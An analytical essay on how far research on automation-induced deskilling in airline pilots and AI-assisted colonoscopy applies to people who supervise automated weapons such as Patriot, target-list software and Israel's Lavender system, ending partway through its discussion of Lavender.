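# How far evidence from cockpit and clinic automation applies to people who supervise lethal weapons

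## Pilots, clinicians and weapon supervisors: the three jobs compared

Weapon supervisors are people who approve, monitor or can stop the target choices or attacks of an automated system. Armed forces have employed them in air defence for decades, and need more of them as software moves into drones and target selection. Much of what people claim about how automation affects these supervisors' skill and judgment comes from research on airline pilots, who have long flown with autopilots, and more recently on doctors who examine patients with the help of AI.

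In one of these studies, experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths on their own after a period of working with a detection program. An officer who writes training rules for missile crews might therefore consider ordering regular practice with the automation switched off, but the study concerns unaided performance, and a missile crew may have no comparable task to do unaided. Whether the finding applies to weapon supervisors depends first on what they and the doctors each do at work.

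### The cockpit and the clinic

On a long flight the autopilot holds height, heading and speed, and a flight computer follows the route the crew entered before departure. The pilots watch displays that show where the aircraft is and which mode the automation is in, talk to air traffic control, and compare fuel and weather with the plan. They can change nearly everything by entering a new route, choosing another mode, or disconnecting the autopilot and flying by hand. But they cannot stop in mid-air. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on human control of weapons, warns that switching to manual flying can be catastrophic for a pilot who has lost track of the aircraft's state.

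The medical example here is colonoscopy. An endoscopist guides a flexible camera through the bowel and looks for growths. In an AI-assisted examination, software marks suspicious spots on the live video. The endoscopist sees the same video the software analyses, can hold the camera still and look again, and decides whether to remove anything. Researchers score this work by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one precancerous growth.

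These two civilian jobs differ in what the machine does. An autopilot flies the aircraft while the pilot supervises, whereas the colonoscopy software is a decision-support system, which recommends a classification or an action and leaves the decision to a person. Weapon supervisors work with both kinds of machine, so an officer looking for a civilian parallel has to ask which military job it matches.

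### Three kinds of weapon supervisor

**The air-defence crew** operates a system that detects, tracks and shoots down aircraft, missiles and drones. The US Army's Patriot is the best-documented case, largely because of John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked with air and missile defence for more than 35 years. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes how the radar detects an object and the software classifies it. The operators then use outside information to judge whether the object is hostile, and apply their rules for opening fire. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, and the crew has few other chances to influence the engagement. The crew can still abort a missile in flight or keep the launchers on standby to prevent any launch.

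Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Course slides on Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) liken the operators to air traffic controllers who must keep track of the traffic but cannot direct it. The comparison with pilots misses this lack of control, since a pilot can steer out of a bad situation but a Patriot operator can only shoot or hold fire.

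**The reviewer of machine-made target lists** works further from the weapon. Software searches surveillance data and proposes people, buildings or vehicles as targets. The reviewer examines the material behind each proposal, then accepts the proposal, rejects it or asks for more information. Other people plan and carry out the strike. Armed forces publish far less about this work than about air defence, so any account of the reviewer's routine can only be an outline.

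Target-list software is decision support, not an autonomous weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the ICRC's current position paper, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention after someone activates them. It treats computerised aids to human decisions as a separate subject. The ICRC's 2019 report cites a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon and 50 used automatic target recognition to advise an operator. The technical difference between the two categories is small, since the same software could trigger a weapon directly.

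The endoscopist's job is the closest civilian match to the reviewer's. One large difference is that the endoscopist looks at the bowel itself, whereas the reviewer may see only data that the software has already selected.

**The overseer of armed drones or loitering munitions** works remotely through a communication link. With an armed drone, the machine may handle flight and navigation while a person controls the targeting, an arrangement the ICRC calls shared control. A loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone, can wait over an area for a target. Some have autonomous modes that attack radars matching a stored radio signature. In such a mode, the person who launched the weapon does not know which radar it will strike, or exactly when and where. Unlike the drone operator, the munition's overseer may be able only to call off the attack, and only while the link works.

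### What the basic terms mean

A person is in the loop if the system waits for that person's approval, and on the loop if the system acts unless the person stops it. Patriot's semi-automatic mode puts the crew in the loop, and its automatic mode puts them on the loop. Writers draw this line in different places. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and count a person who approves a target the machine chose as already on the loop. Their practical reason is that approval can turn into a veto with a deadline when only seconds remain. It is simpler to classify a weapon by what it does if the person does nothing.

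Deskilling is the loss of an ability because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. The standard recent example is a colonoscopy study in Poland of endoscopists who had each done more than 2,000 examinations. The Hospitalist reported that their unaided adenoma detection rate fell by six percentage points after they began using AI. The study was observational, as Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the drop. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, said in Scientific American that the effect needs confirmation and that no established remedy exists. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has extended the idea to moral deskilling, the loss of the ability to notice, weigh and act on moral considerations because people no longer have occasion to practise it.

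Writers on weapons also use "de-skilling" more loosely, which causes confusion. Bode and Watts write that the US Army "de-skilled" its Patriot operators between the two Gulf wars, meaning that it cut training and put less experienced people at the controls. A soldier fresh out of a short course never had the skill, so he cannot have lost it to automation. Practice with the machine switched off might preserve the endoscopists' ability, but a novice first needs to be taught, and a before-and-after study of veteran doctors does not measure how much training he lacks.

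Automation bias covers two kinds of error. A commission error means following a machine's wrong advice, as when a Patriot crew in 2003 mistakenly shot down an allied British Tornado that the system had classified as a missile. An omission error means missing something because the machine gave no alert. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which the driver was watching a film when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

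Complacency is the slackening of attention that often precedes such errors. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested Autopilot and admitted missing exits because he was busy with emails and calls. Bode and Watts treat complacency and automation bias as the same thing, but one reason to keep them apart is that a complacent supervisor makes no mistake while the machine is right. A crew's clean record is therefore weak evidence of how closely it has been watching.

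Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing: rejecting a machine's advice when it is correct. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Bode and Watts point out that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly displayed the aircraft's change of altitude, but the operators disregarded it. The example is imperfect because the crew, in the middle of a sea fight, may have misread the display rather than distrusted it. It still shows that a rule that only teaches crews to doubt the machine can also get people killed.

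### Who has borrowed the civilian evidence, and for what

As early as 1992, Hawley wrote a working paper that summarised the research on people and automation and applied it to air-defence command. The Army's system and training developers did not act on his warnings. After the Patriot shootdowns, a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted in the paper everything that happened to the system in the 2003 war. This account is Hawley's own, and it is easier to foresee the kinds of failure than how often they will occur. Still, this is close to a real test of applying research from other fields to weapon supervision, and the research passed it.

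In his history, Hawley also describes how Patriot's automatic mode borrowed its engagement logic from Safeguard, an American system meant to destroy incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the air is more cluttered and misidentification is more likely. Hawley blames much of Patriot's later trouble on the Army's failure to think through that difference.

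The ICRC used experience with civilian automation to support its legal position that states should agree limits on autonomy in weapons. In June 2018 it convened independent experts on autonomy, AI and robotics, and its 2019 report drew on their knowledge of industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars. It concluded that a person on the loop needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working means of doing so. Even then, three problems remain: automation bias, poor awareness at the moment of intervention, and the "moral buffer", in which operators shift responsibility onto the machine.

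For that purpose, the jobs need to match only loosely. If a pilot in regulated airspace needs time and awareness to take over, a missile crew in a war surely does too. But to decide how many hours of unaided practice a crew should get, the officer writing the training rules needs to know the size of an effect in people doing similar work. The ICRC report gives principles and kinds of failure, but no such number.

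Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems and closely examined four that had brought down airliners or friendly aircraft. They argue that as armies handed more tasks to machines, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, keeping a role that is small but impossibly complex. They explain this difficulty using civilian and military research on human performance. Monitors have either too much or too little to do, and they lose their understanding of how the machine reaches its decisions. Bode and Watts want international law to require meaningful human control, and they see air defence as a bad precedent that states have quietly accepted.

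The study's account of the changed job is persuasive, but it is weaker as evidence about skill. It relies on public sources and on cases chosen because each had ended in disaster, so it can show how supervision fails but not how often. It also did not test operators before and after automation, as the Polish researchers tried to do with doctors.

Other writers simply set civilian and military cases side by side. Kahn and colleagues use Tesla to illustrate the user's part in automation bias, Airbus and Boeing to illustrate design, and Patriot and Aegis to illustrate the organisation. Because each case illustrates a different cause, the comparison cannot show whether the behaviour of drivers or pilots predicts that of a missile crew. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article in Military Times, describes a medical treatment machine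 that halted so often with obscure error messages that its operators restarted it dozens or hundreds of times a day. In one case the machine delivered repeated overdoses. Among weapon supervisors, a similar habit seems most likely in a reviewer with a long queue of proposed targets. An air-defence crew that rarely has to decide on a launch has less chance to acquire it.

How close the match is in a given case depends on six features of the work. They include ground truth (an independent standard that settles whether a decision was correct) and outcome feedback (information the decision-maker receives about whether the decision was correct). Rarity matters partly through the base rate, the share of cases of the kind the person is looking for.

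| | Airline pilot | Endoscopist | Weapon supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Instruments and flight recorders show what the aircraft did | A laboratory examines removed tissue; a growth nobody saw leaves no sample | An aircraft has one true identity; a person's legal status can change rapidly before a strike, as the ICRC stresses |
| Outcome feedback | The aircraft responds within seconds | Laboratory results come within days; missed growths may surface years later | Sometimes none: Hawley doubts that the crew that hit a US Navy F-18 in 2003 knew for certain what it had engaged |
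| Rarity of the real event | Real flights on every working day; few emergencies | Real patients on every working day; growths are common | Long watches without an engagement in air defence; real cases in every list for the reviewer |
| Deliberate deception | Rare, apart from false navigation signals near war zones | None from the disease | Enemies use spoofing, hacking and other countermeasures, according to the ICRC |
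| Time pressure | Hours of cruise; seconds in some emergencies | Minutes, with the option to stop and look again | About 6 to 10 seconds from detection to firing for several air-defence systems in Bode and Watts; no such physical limit for a target list |
| Moral weight | Keeps the people on board safe | Treats a patient who has consented | Approves, or fails to stop, an attack that may kill |

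## State exactly what the aviation and medical studies found

The claim that "automation erodes skill" is too vague to test on a missile crew, because it doesn't specify whose skill, at what task, or after how much automation. An officer who wants to apply the finding should first specify who was studied, what task they did, which machine they had used and how much, and how much worse they did on which measure. When the findings are stated this precisely, the studies of pilots and endoscopists support narrower claims than people usually draw from them.

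### Airline pilots in a simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours and reported spending 73% of that time in aircraft with a flight computer. A pilot working for the researchers sat in the other seat and did whatever the participant delegated, but gave no advice.

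The researchers removed the automation piece by piece. To test hand control, they had the pilots fly with the autopilot, by hand with a flight director (a display that shows how to move the controls), and by hand using only the basic instruments. To test navigation, they took away the flight computer and left the pilots with charts and older radio beacons. To test diagnosis, they secretly disabled the system that warns of failures and then made instruments give false readings. The pilots also reported how often they practised each skill.

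| Task without the usual automation | Error | How often | Pilots who practised it at least sometimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying an arrival from basic instruments | Speed off by more than 10 knots | 7 of 48 assignments (15%) | 2 of 16 |
| Flying an arrival from basic instruments | Altitude off by more than 300 feet | 5 of 48 assignments (10%) | 2 of 16 |
| Navigating by radio beacon | Did not set the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots (25%) | 0 of 16 |
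| Navigating by radio beacon | Misplaced the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 pilots (44%) | 0 of 16 |
| Navigating by radio beacon | Descended below the published minimum | 3 of 16 pilots (19%) | 0 of 16 |
| Navigating by radio beacon | Flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 pilots (38%) | 0 of 16 |
| Handling false instruments | Followed a bad altimeter off the assigned altitude | 12 of 16 pilots (75%) | 7 of 16 |
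| Handling false instruments | Followed a bad heading indicator off the assigned heading | 6 of 16 pilots (38%) | 7 of 16 |
| Handling false instruments | Set off the stall warning after all airspeed readings failed | 15 of 16 pilots (94%) | 7 of 16 |

Pilots still flew fairly well by hand. On arrival, they missed 4 of 48 speed assignments even with the autopilot on, and the three conditions did not differ significantly. The one clear difference came in the climb after an abandoned landing, where pilots surprisingly did worse with partial automation than with none. They missed 12 of 32 speed assignments when flying by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle, but only 2 of 32 when flying from basic instruments.

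The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight, and only one completed the navigation test without an error. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the radio beacon correctly, so the equipment was not the obstacle. Those who made errors had stopped checking the chart and working out what had to happen next. The pilots noticed the faulty instruments, and nearly all of them remarked on each one. But five never compared the faulty altimeter with the working ones in the same cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 14 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots got at least four stall warnings.

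The study found little evidence that practice protects these skills. Pilots who reported recent hand-flying practice did not make fewer errors to a statistically significant degree. The seven who sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. No pilots practised beacon navigation, so the study could not test whether practice helped with it.

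About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). With only 16 pilots, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. It is also unclear whether mind-wandering caused the errors, because pilots who are weak at navigation may pay less attention to it.

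Casner and colleagues also had no earlier test of the same pilots. They inferred a loss because the pilots had once trained in the skills, and they used older research to interpret it. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, stopped their flying for four months, and tested them again. The trainees' hand control held up well, but their memory for procedures and awareness of position got worse. Those trainees had stopped flying, whereas airline pilots keep flying and can still follow what the computer does. A 2010 study by Ebbatson and colleagues found some decline in airline pilots' hand flying, and Casner and colleagues interpreted their own results the same way.

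An officer could therefore cite the finding that experienced airline pilots, who had mastered manual flying before years of heavy automation, still controlled a simulated aircraft by hand but often lost track of the route and mishandled instrument faults when the automation was gone. Casner and colleagues warn that weaker initial training might invalidate their findings. Patriot operators fresh out of a short course never had the mastery these pilots had, so even the reassuring finding about hand control may not apply to them.

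### Endoscopists at four Polish centres

The Polish colonoscopy study does have a measurement from before the doctors began using AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 endoscopists with an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Their four centres introduced detection software in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. After that, the software was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

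The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly three months before and three months after the software arrived, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The data therefore fit anything from a barely noticeable drop to the loss of more than a third of the original rate. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after, although these numbers are too small to settle much.

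The study compared the rate before and after doctors received the software, but it had no control group of similar doctors who never received it. The software's effect therefore cannot be separated from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time.

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that this extra workload could have lowered detection. But the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and screening had just stopped, so the doctors may not have been busier overall.

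A change in the patients is harder to rule out. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma after the software arrived were still 0.69 times the earlier odds. However, in 37% of cases they did not know why the doctor had ordered the examination. They also point out that rates fell the most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, which could be regression to the mean. A group that scores unusually high once tends to score lower the next time, even if nothing else changes.

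In the second period, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used the software and in 22.4% when they did not. Before they ever used it, they had found adenomas in 28.4%. If the software had only weakened their unaided search, the aided rate should have been at least as high as the original rate. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have become less careful even with help. Chance could also explain part of the gap, because the aided rate did not differ significantly from the original one.

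Even if the drop is real, it may not be a loss of ability. Osmani doubts that a clinician with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors changed their habits instead. The researchers similarly suspect that people who rely on advice become less motivated and less focused without it. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less when they had AI assistance. They infer that doctors begin to look for the software's markings instead of for polyps.

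In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study a source of hypotheses, not of firm conclusions. They also compare the result with aviation research in which automation weakened pilots' manual skills. If Casner and colleagues are right, the findings on manual skills are the less relevant half of the aviation evidence, because finding a growth on a screen depends more on attention and search than on hand control.

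In the Polish study, veteran endoscopists alternated between days with and without detection software. On days without it, they found adenomas in fewer patients than they had three months earlier. The study could not isolate the reasons.

### Newer colonoscopy studies

One trial makes a lasting loss of ability seem less likely. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, done before they used detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

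| | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. The experienced group's odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes the Polish study's central estimate of 0.69 but overlaps its confidence interval. The studies also used different measures, since the Norwegian doctors judged polyp size by eye and the Polish researchers counted growths that a laboratory had identified as adenomas.

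Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors still used the software on some days and worked unaided on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it entirely. On this view, the loss lasts only as long as people keep using the software. By analogy, a weapon crew whose system fails for an afternoon resembles the Polish doctors, and a crew that must work without it for months resembles the Norwegian ones.

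Other explanations are less reassuring. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Among the less experienced, about 17 months of ordinary learning between the first and last phases could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of these seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

A Japanese study also challenges the timing explanation. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years, with the software installed in half of its examination units. The 53 endoscopists (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) worked both with and without the software throughout, much as the Polish doctors did, yet their unaided detection did not decline. Those who had detected the most adenomas at the start improved further, and the others'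 detection stayed the same. But doctors could have improved over three years for unrelated reasons, and the research team included people who had developed the software.

The conclusion may also depend on what one counts. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that the Japanese doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without the software and 0.7% with it. A unit that tracked only its overall detection rate would have missed this difference. Henry and East suggest that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Okumura answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that these percentages represent 31 and 16 cancers, and that unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely cause. He also doubts that the software would affect the detection of such large lesions.

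Secondhand summaries are a poor substitute for the studies. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese research, reports that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but every doctor in the Polish study was a veteran. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, fairly treats the Polish result as a signal that needs confirmation. But he reports that his search found direct evidence on deskilling only in that study, although the Norwegian and Japanese results had both come out before he last searched in August 2026.

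Some writers expect that supervising automation will build new monitoring skills in place of the old ones. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the Polish study's title, suggest that doctors who no longer scan every frame for polyps can attend more to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found better quality scores among endoscopists who had trained with detection software. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, a study of surgical suturing, learners who had practised with AI guidance outperformed a control group even when unguided. But the researchers in both training studies measured how well people did the task itself, not how well they caught a machine's mistakes, which is the skill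 a monitor needs. Automation also freed attention for Casner and colleagues' pilots, but their minds wandered 20% of the time with the autopilot flying, against 7% when they flew by hand from basic instruments.

### When an effect carries over

An effect found in cockpits or clinics also applies to weapon supervisors if the same mechanism produces it and the conditions it depends on are present. Both points need a definite answer before anyone applies a figure from the aviation or medical studies to weapon supervisors.

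How far the Polish result applies to people who review target lists depends on why the detection rate fell. If the centres saw different patients, the result has no bearing on reviewers. If the doctors had learned to wait for a marker on the screen, the same could happen to a reviewer who normally sees surveillance images with the software's suggestions already drawn on them. That reviewer would search badly whenever the markers were missing, but might recover quickly. If the doctors had lost the ability to recognise growths, a reviewer could face a slower and more lasting decline, and would need retraining rather than a reminder to look.

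The conditions determine the size of the effect, and sometimes whether it occurs at all. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, in *External Validity* (2014), set out when researchers can carry a causal effect from one population to another. The simplest version of their transport formula is:

effect in the new setting = Σ<sub>z</sub> (effect at z in the original study) × (share of z in the new setting)

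Here z stands for a condition that changes the size of the effect, such as how clear an image is. The sign Σ means that one works out the product for every value of z and adds the results. In Pearl and Bareinboim's notation the formula reads:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means that someone deliberately introduces x, and the star marks the new setting. The formula assumes that the two settings share a mechanism, so that the effect at each value of z is the same in both. It also assumes that z covers every relevant difference between them. In this simple form, the automation must not change how often each value of z occurs.

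In a hypothetical clinic, doctors' unaided detection rate falls after a year with detection software, by 2 percentage points on sharp images and 10 on blurred ones. Three-quarters of the clinic's images are sharp, so its overall loss is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 points. A military unit that reviews drone footage gets sharp images only 30% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6 points. An officer who applied the clinic's figure to the unit would underestimate the loss by almost half.

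Now suppose the unit's footage also contains decoys, so that 20% of the images are sharp and genuine, 50% are blurred and genuine, and 30% show decoys. The sum becomes 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × the loss on decoys, or 5.4 points plus an unknown amount. The last term can't be estimated from the clinic's data, which include no decoys. If the loss on decoys could be anywhere from 0 to 40 points, the total could be anywhere from 5.4 to 17.4 points, and studying more patients would not narrow that range.

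An analyst can unintentionally hide the gap by dropping the decoys and rescaling the remaining shares. This gives 7.7 points, but it relies on the untested assumption that people lose as much on decoys as on the average genuine image.

The published studies rarely provide even the terms that the formula could use. Budzyń and colleagues report results for separate centres, but the samples are small. At one centre the rate fell by 8.4 points, with a confidence interval from a 17.4-point fall to a 0.6-point rise. Casner and colleagues had too few pilots to divide into groups. From evidence this limited, an officer can at best take the direction of an effect and a list of conditions to check. The size of the effect has to come from tests on people who do the military job.

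### Lindsay's case that war lacks the right conditions

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Jon Lindsay gives a general reason to expect that war will lack the conditions of civilian life. He argues that commercial AI succeeds where organisations have plenty of representative data and broadly agree on what they want. Both depend on stable institutions, such as shared technical standards, common rules and enforceable agreements. War breaks out where such institutions have failed, and even people fighting on the same side often disagree about aims and legitimate targets.

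Lindsay tests this against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell drew up for tasks that suit machine learning. They include well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of past examples, clear feedback on clear goals, and a task that does not change quickly. Lindsay finds all eight complicated in war. Tolerance for error is the easiest to meet, because commanders accept that some bombs will miss, though they accept far less error in a hostage rescue. He also finds it ironic that people expect AI to speed up war, since faster change would undermine one of these conditions.

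In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down ballistic missiles, a task close to air defence. Parnas argued that the software would have to work the first time, against weapons and decoys whose characteristics nobody could know before the battle. Military software usually becomes reliable because people repair it in the field. In Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs, whereas an airline autopilot flies every day and engineers can correct its faults between flights.

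In 2017, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell excluded tasks that need long chains of reasoning or common sense. Newer systems handle such tasks far better, so those parts of the argument are out of date. The conditions about data, feedback and stability are less dated because they concern the world in which the software operates. If nobody has seen an enemy weapon, even a more capable model has no examples of it to learn from.

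Lindsay writes about where automation works, not how it affects the people who work with it, so applying the argument to skill takes a further step. The pilots had built their habits around machines that seldom fail, and the endoscopists did similar examinations every working day. If war makes a weapon system fail more often or in unfamiliar ways, its supervisor works under conditions that those studies did not cover. Frequent errors might keep a crew alert, while unfamiliar ones might be harder to catch. Lindsay's argument is therefore a reason to distrust figures from those studies when they are applied to weapon supervisors, but it does not show that these supervisors lose more skill than pilots do.

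Armed forces turn much of their work into routine, and Lindsay expects automation to do best there, in fields such as logistics, administration and intelligence analysis. Someone who reviews target lists may therefore have steadier data than someone who oversees a loitering munition, but who counts as a legitimate target is the kind of judgment Lindsay expects people to dispute. An air-defence crew can watch the same airliners on the same routes for months, but those stable conditions can end on the first night of a war.

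## Ask whether there is a right answer to score against

An officer can show that a skill has declined only if someone can score it against a known right answer. Casner and colleagues could count their pilots' errors because each pilot had an assigned altitude and course to hold, and the simulator recorded the altitude and course flown. The researchers had to choose a tolerance, such as 300 feet, and they would have counted more errors with a stricter one, but nobody could dispute where the aircraft was.

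In a clinic, a pathologist examines each tissue sample an endoscopist removes, and only confirmed adenomas count toward the adenoma detection rate. The endoscopist therefore cannot raise the rate by cutting out harmless tissue.

Weapon supervisors have no such laboratory. If an army copied the Polish measure and tracked the share of surveillance files in which a reviewer finds a target, a reviewer could raise that share by approving more people. Armies can easily count output. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, boasted that analysts had once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that software produced 100 a day, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald. To count correct decisions, an army would also have to know which of those targets were lawful.

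### Medicine's standard is imperfect too

The laboratory's answer is itself a judgment. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) had 115 American pathologists each read slides from 60 of 240 breast biopsies, then compared the 6,900 readings with the consensus of three experts.

The pathologists' diagnoses matched the experts' 75% of the time. They matched on 96% of invasive cancers and 87% of harmless samples, but on only 48% of samples with atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it. Even the three experts had all reached the same diagnosis on only 75% of the cases before they met to discuss them.

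The test was harder than ordinary practice because the researchers included extra borderline cases and showed the pathologists only one slide per case. The colonoscopy studies also concern a different organ and a simpler question, whether a growth is an adenoma. Even so, a critic of military uses of AI can't fairly claim that medicine has perfect answers and war has none.

Disagreement among pathologists does little harm to a study of deskilling if it stays steady. If they mislabel the same small share of growths before and after the software arrives, both detection rates will be slightly off, but the mislabelling will not create a fall of six percentage points. The tissue also stays the same, so another pathologist can look at the slide years later.

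### What makes a target lawful

For a weapon supervisor, the standard is whether the person or object was a lawful target. That depends on physical identity, legal status and proportionality, which differ greatly in how well anyone can check them afterwards.

Physical identity is the simplest case. Wreckage or flight records can establish whether an object on a radar screen was a missile or an airliner, even if the crew never finds out. The Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down was an aircraft, not a missile, however one interprets the rules.

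For some objects, correct identification also nearly answers the legal question. The ICRC calls tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars military objectives by nature, because their contribution to the enemy's fighting varies little with circumstances. A trainer can therefore score the overseer of a munition that targets radars much like an air-defence crew. A requisitioned civilian truck, however, is a military objective only while it serves a military use, such as carrying soldiers to the front. If the munition targets trucks, recognising one correctly does little to answer the legal question, since fleeing civilians may drive similar trucks.

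People are harder to classify. Enemy soldiers are usually lawful targets, but they gain protection when they surrender or when wounds leave them defenceless. Civilians lose their protection only while they directly take part in hostilities. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, explains the three tests in ICRC guidance for direct participation: the act must be harmful enough, it must cause the harm directly, and it must have a "belligerent nexus", meaning a link to the conflict. An observer can see the first two, but the third depends heavily on what the person intends.

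The ICRC's example is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who acts for personal gain remains protected, while one who wants to help the enemy is a lawful target for as long as the participation lasts. In machine learning terms, this is a classification problem in which identical inputs can have different correct labels. Suppose cameras record 100 thefts that look alike, 60 for gain and 40 for the enemy. From the footage alone, neither a person nor a program can expect to label more than 60% correctly, which is the score for calling every thief an ordinary criminal. A reviewer who scores 60% may therefore have lost no skill. In general, the ceiling is the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the share of cases with one of the two labels.

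Better evidence would help only up to a point. A fighter's status can change within seconds, so a label that was right when the reviewer approved it may be wrong when the bomb lands. Lawyers also dispute the ICRC's guidance, so two of them could know every fact about a person and still disagree on the label.

Vestner expects software to make these categories more definite. Treaty law requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. An army that uses software has to pick a number, such as 80% certainty, and trainers could then score supervisors on whether they respected it. This improves consistency. But a rating of 80% is accurate only if about 80 of every 100 people who receive it are lawful targets. To check that, the army needs confirmed cases, and it started using ratings because it had so few confirmed cases.

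Proportionality is the hardest to score. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and no treaty defines "excessive". Part of the judgment is a forecast, such as how many people are in a building, which investigators can sometimes compare with the number of dead. They cannot test the weighing of harm against advantage this way. Legality depends on what commanders could expect beforehand, so the actual death toll does not prove a decision right or wrong. Vestner describes a computer model that assigns weights to civilian lives and military gains and compares them, but someone still has to choose the weights, which is the judgment in dispute.

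### Lavender and the 90% figure

Israel's Lavender system rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Much of what the public knows about it comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, republished by the AI Incident Database. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting.

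According to these officers, developers trained the software on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for similar traits, and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. The Post investigation lists some of the traits, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones and addresses. People rated above a threshold became potential targets, up to 37,000 at the peak.

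Abraham reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. They found the system 90% accurate at identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the army then approved it for general use.

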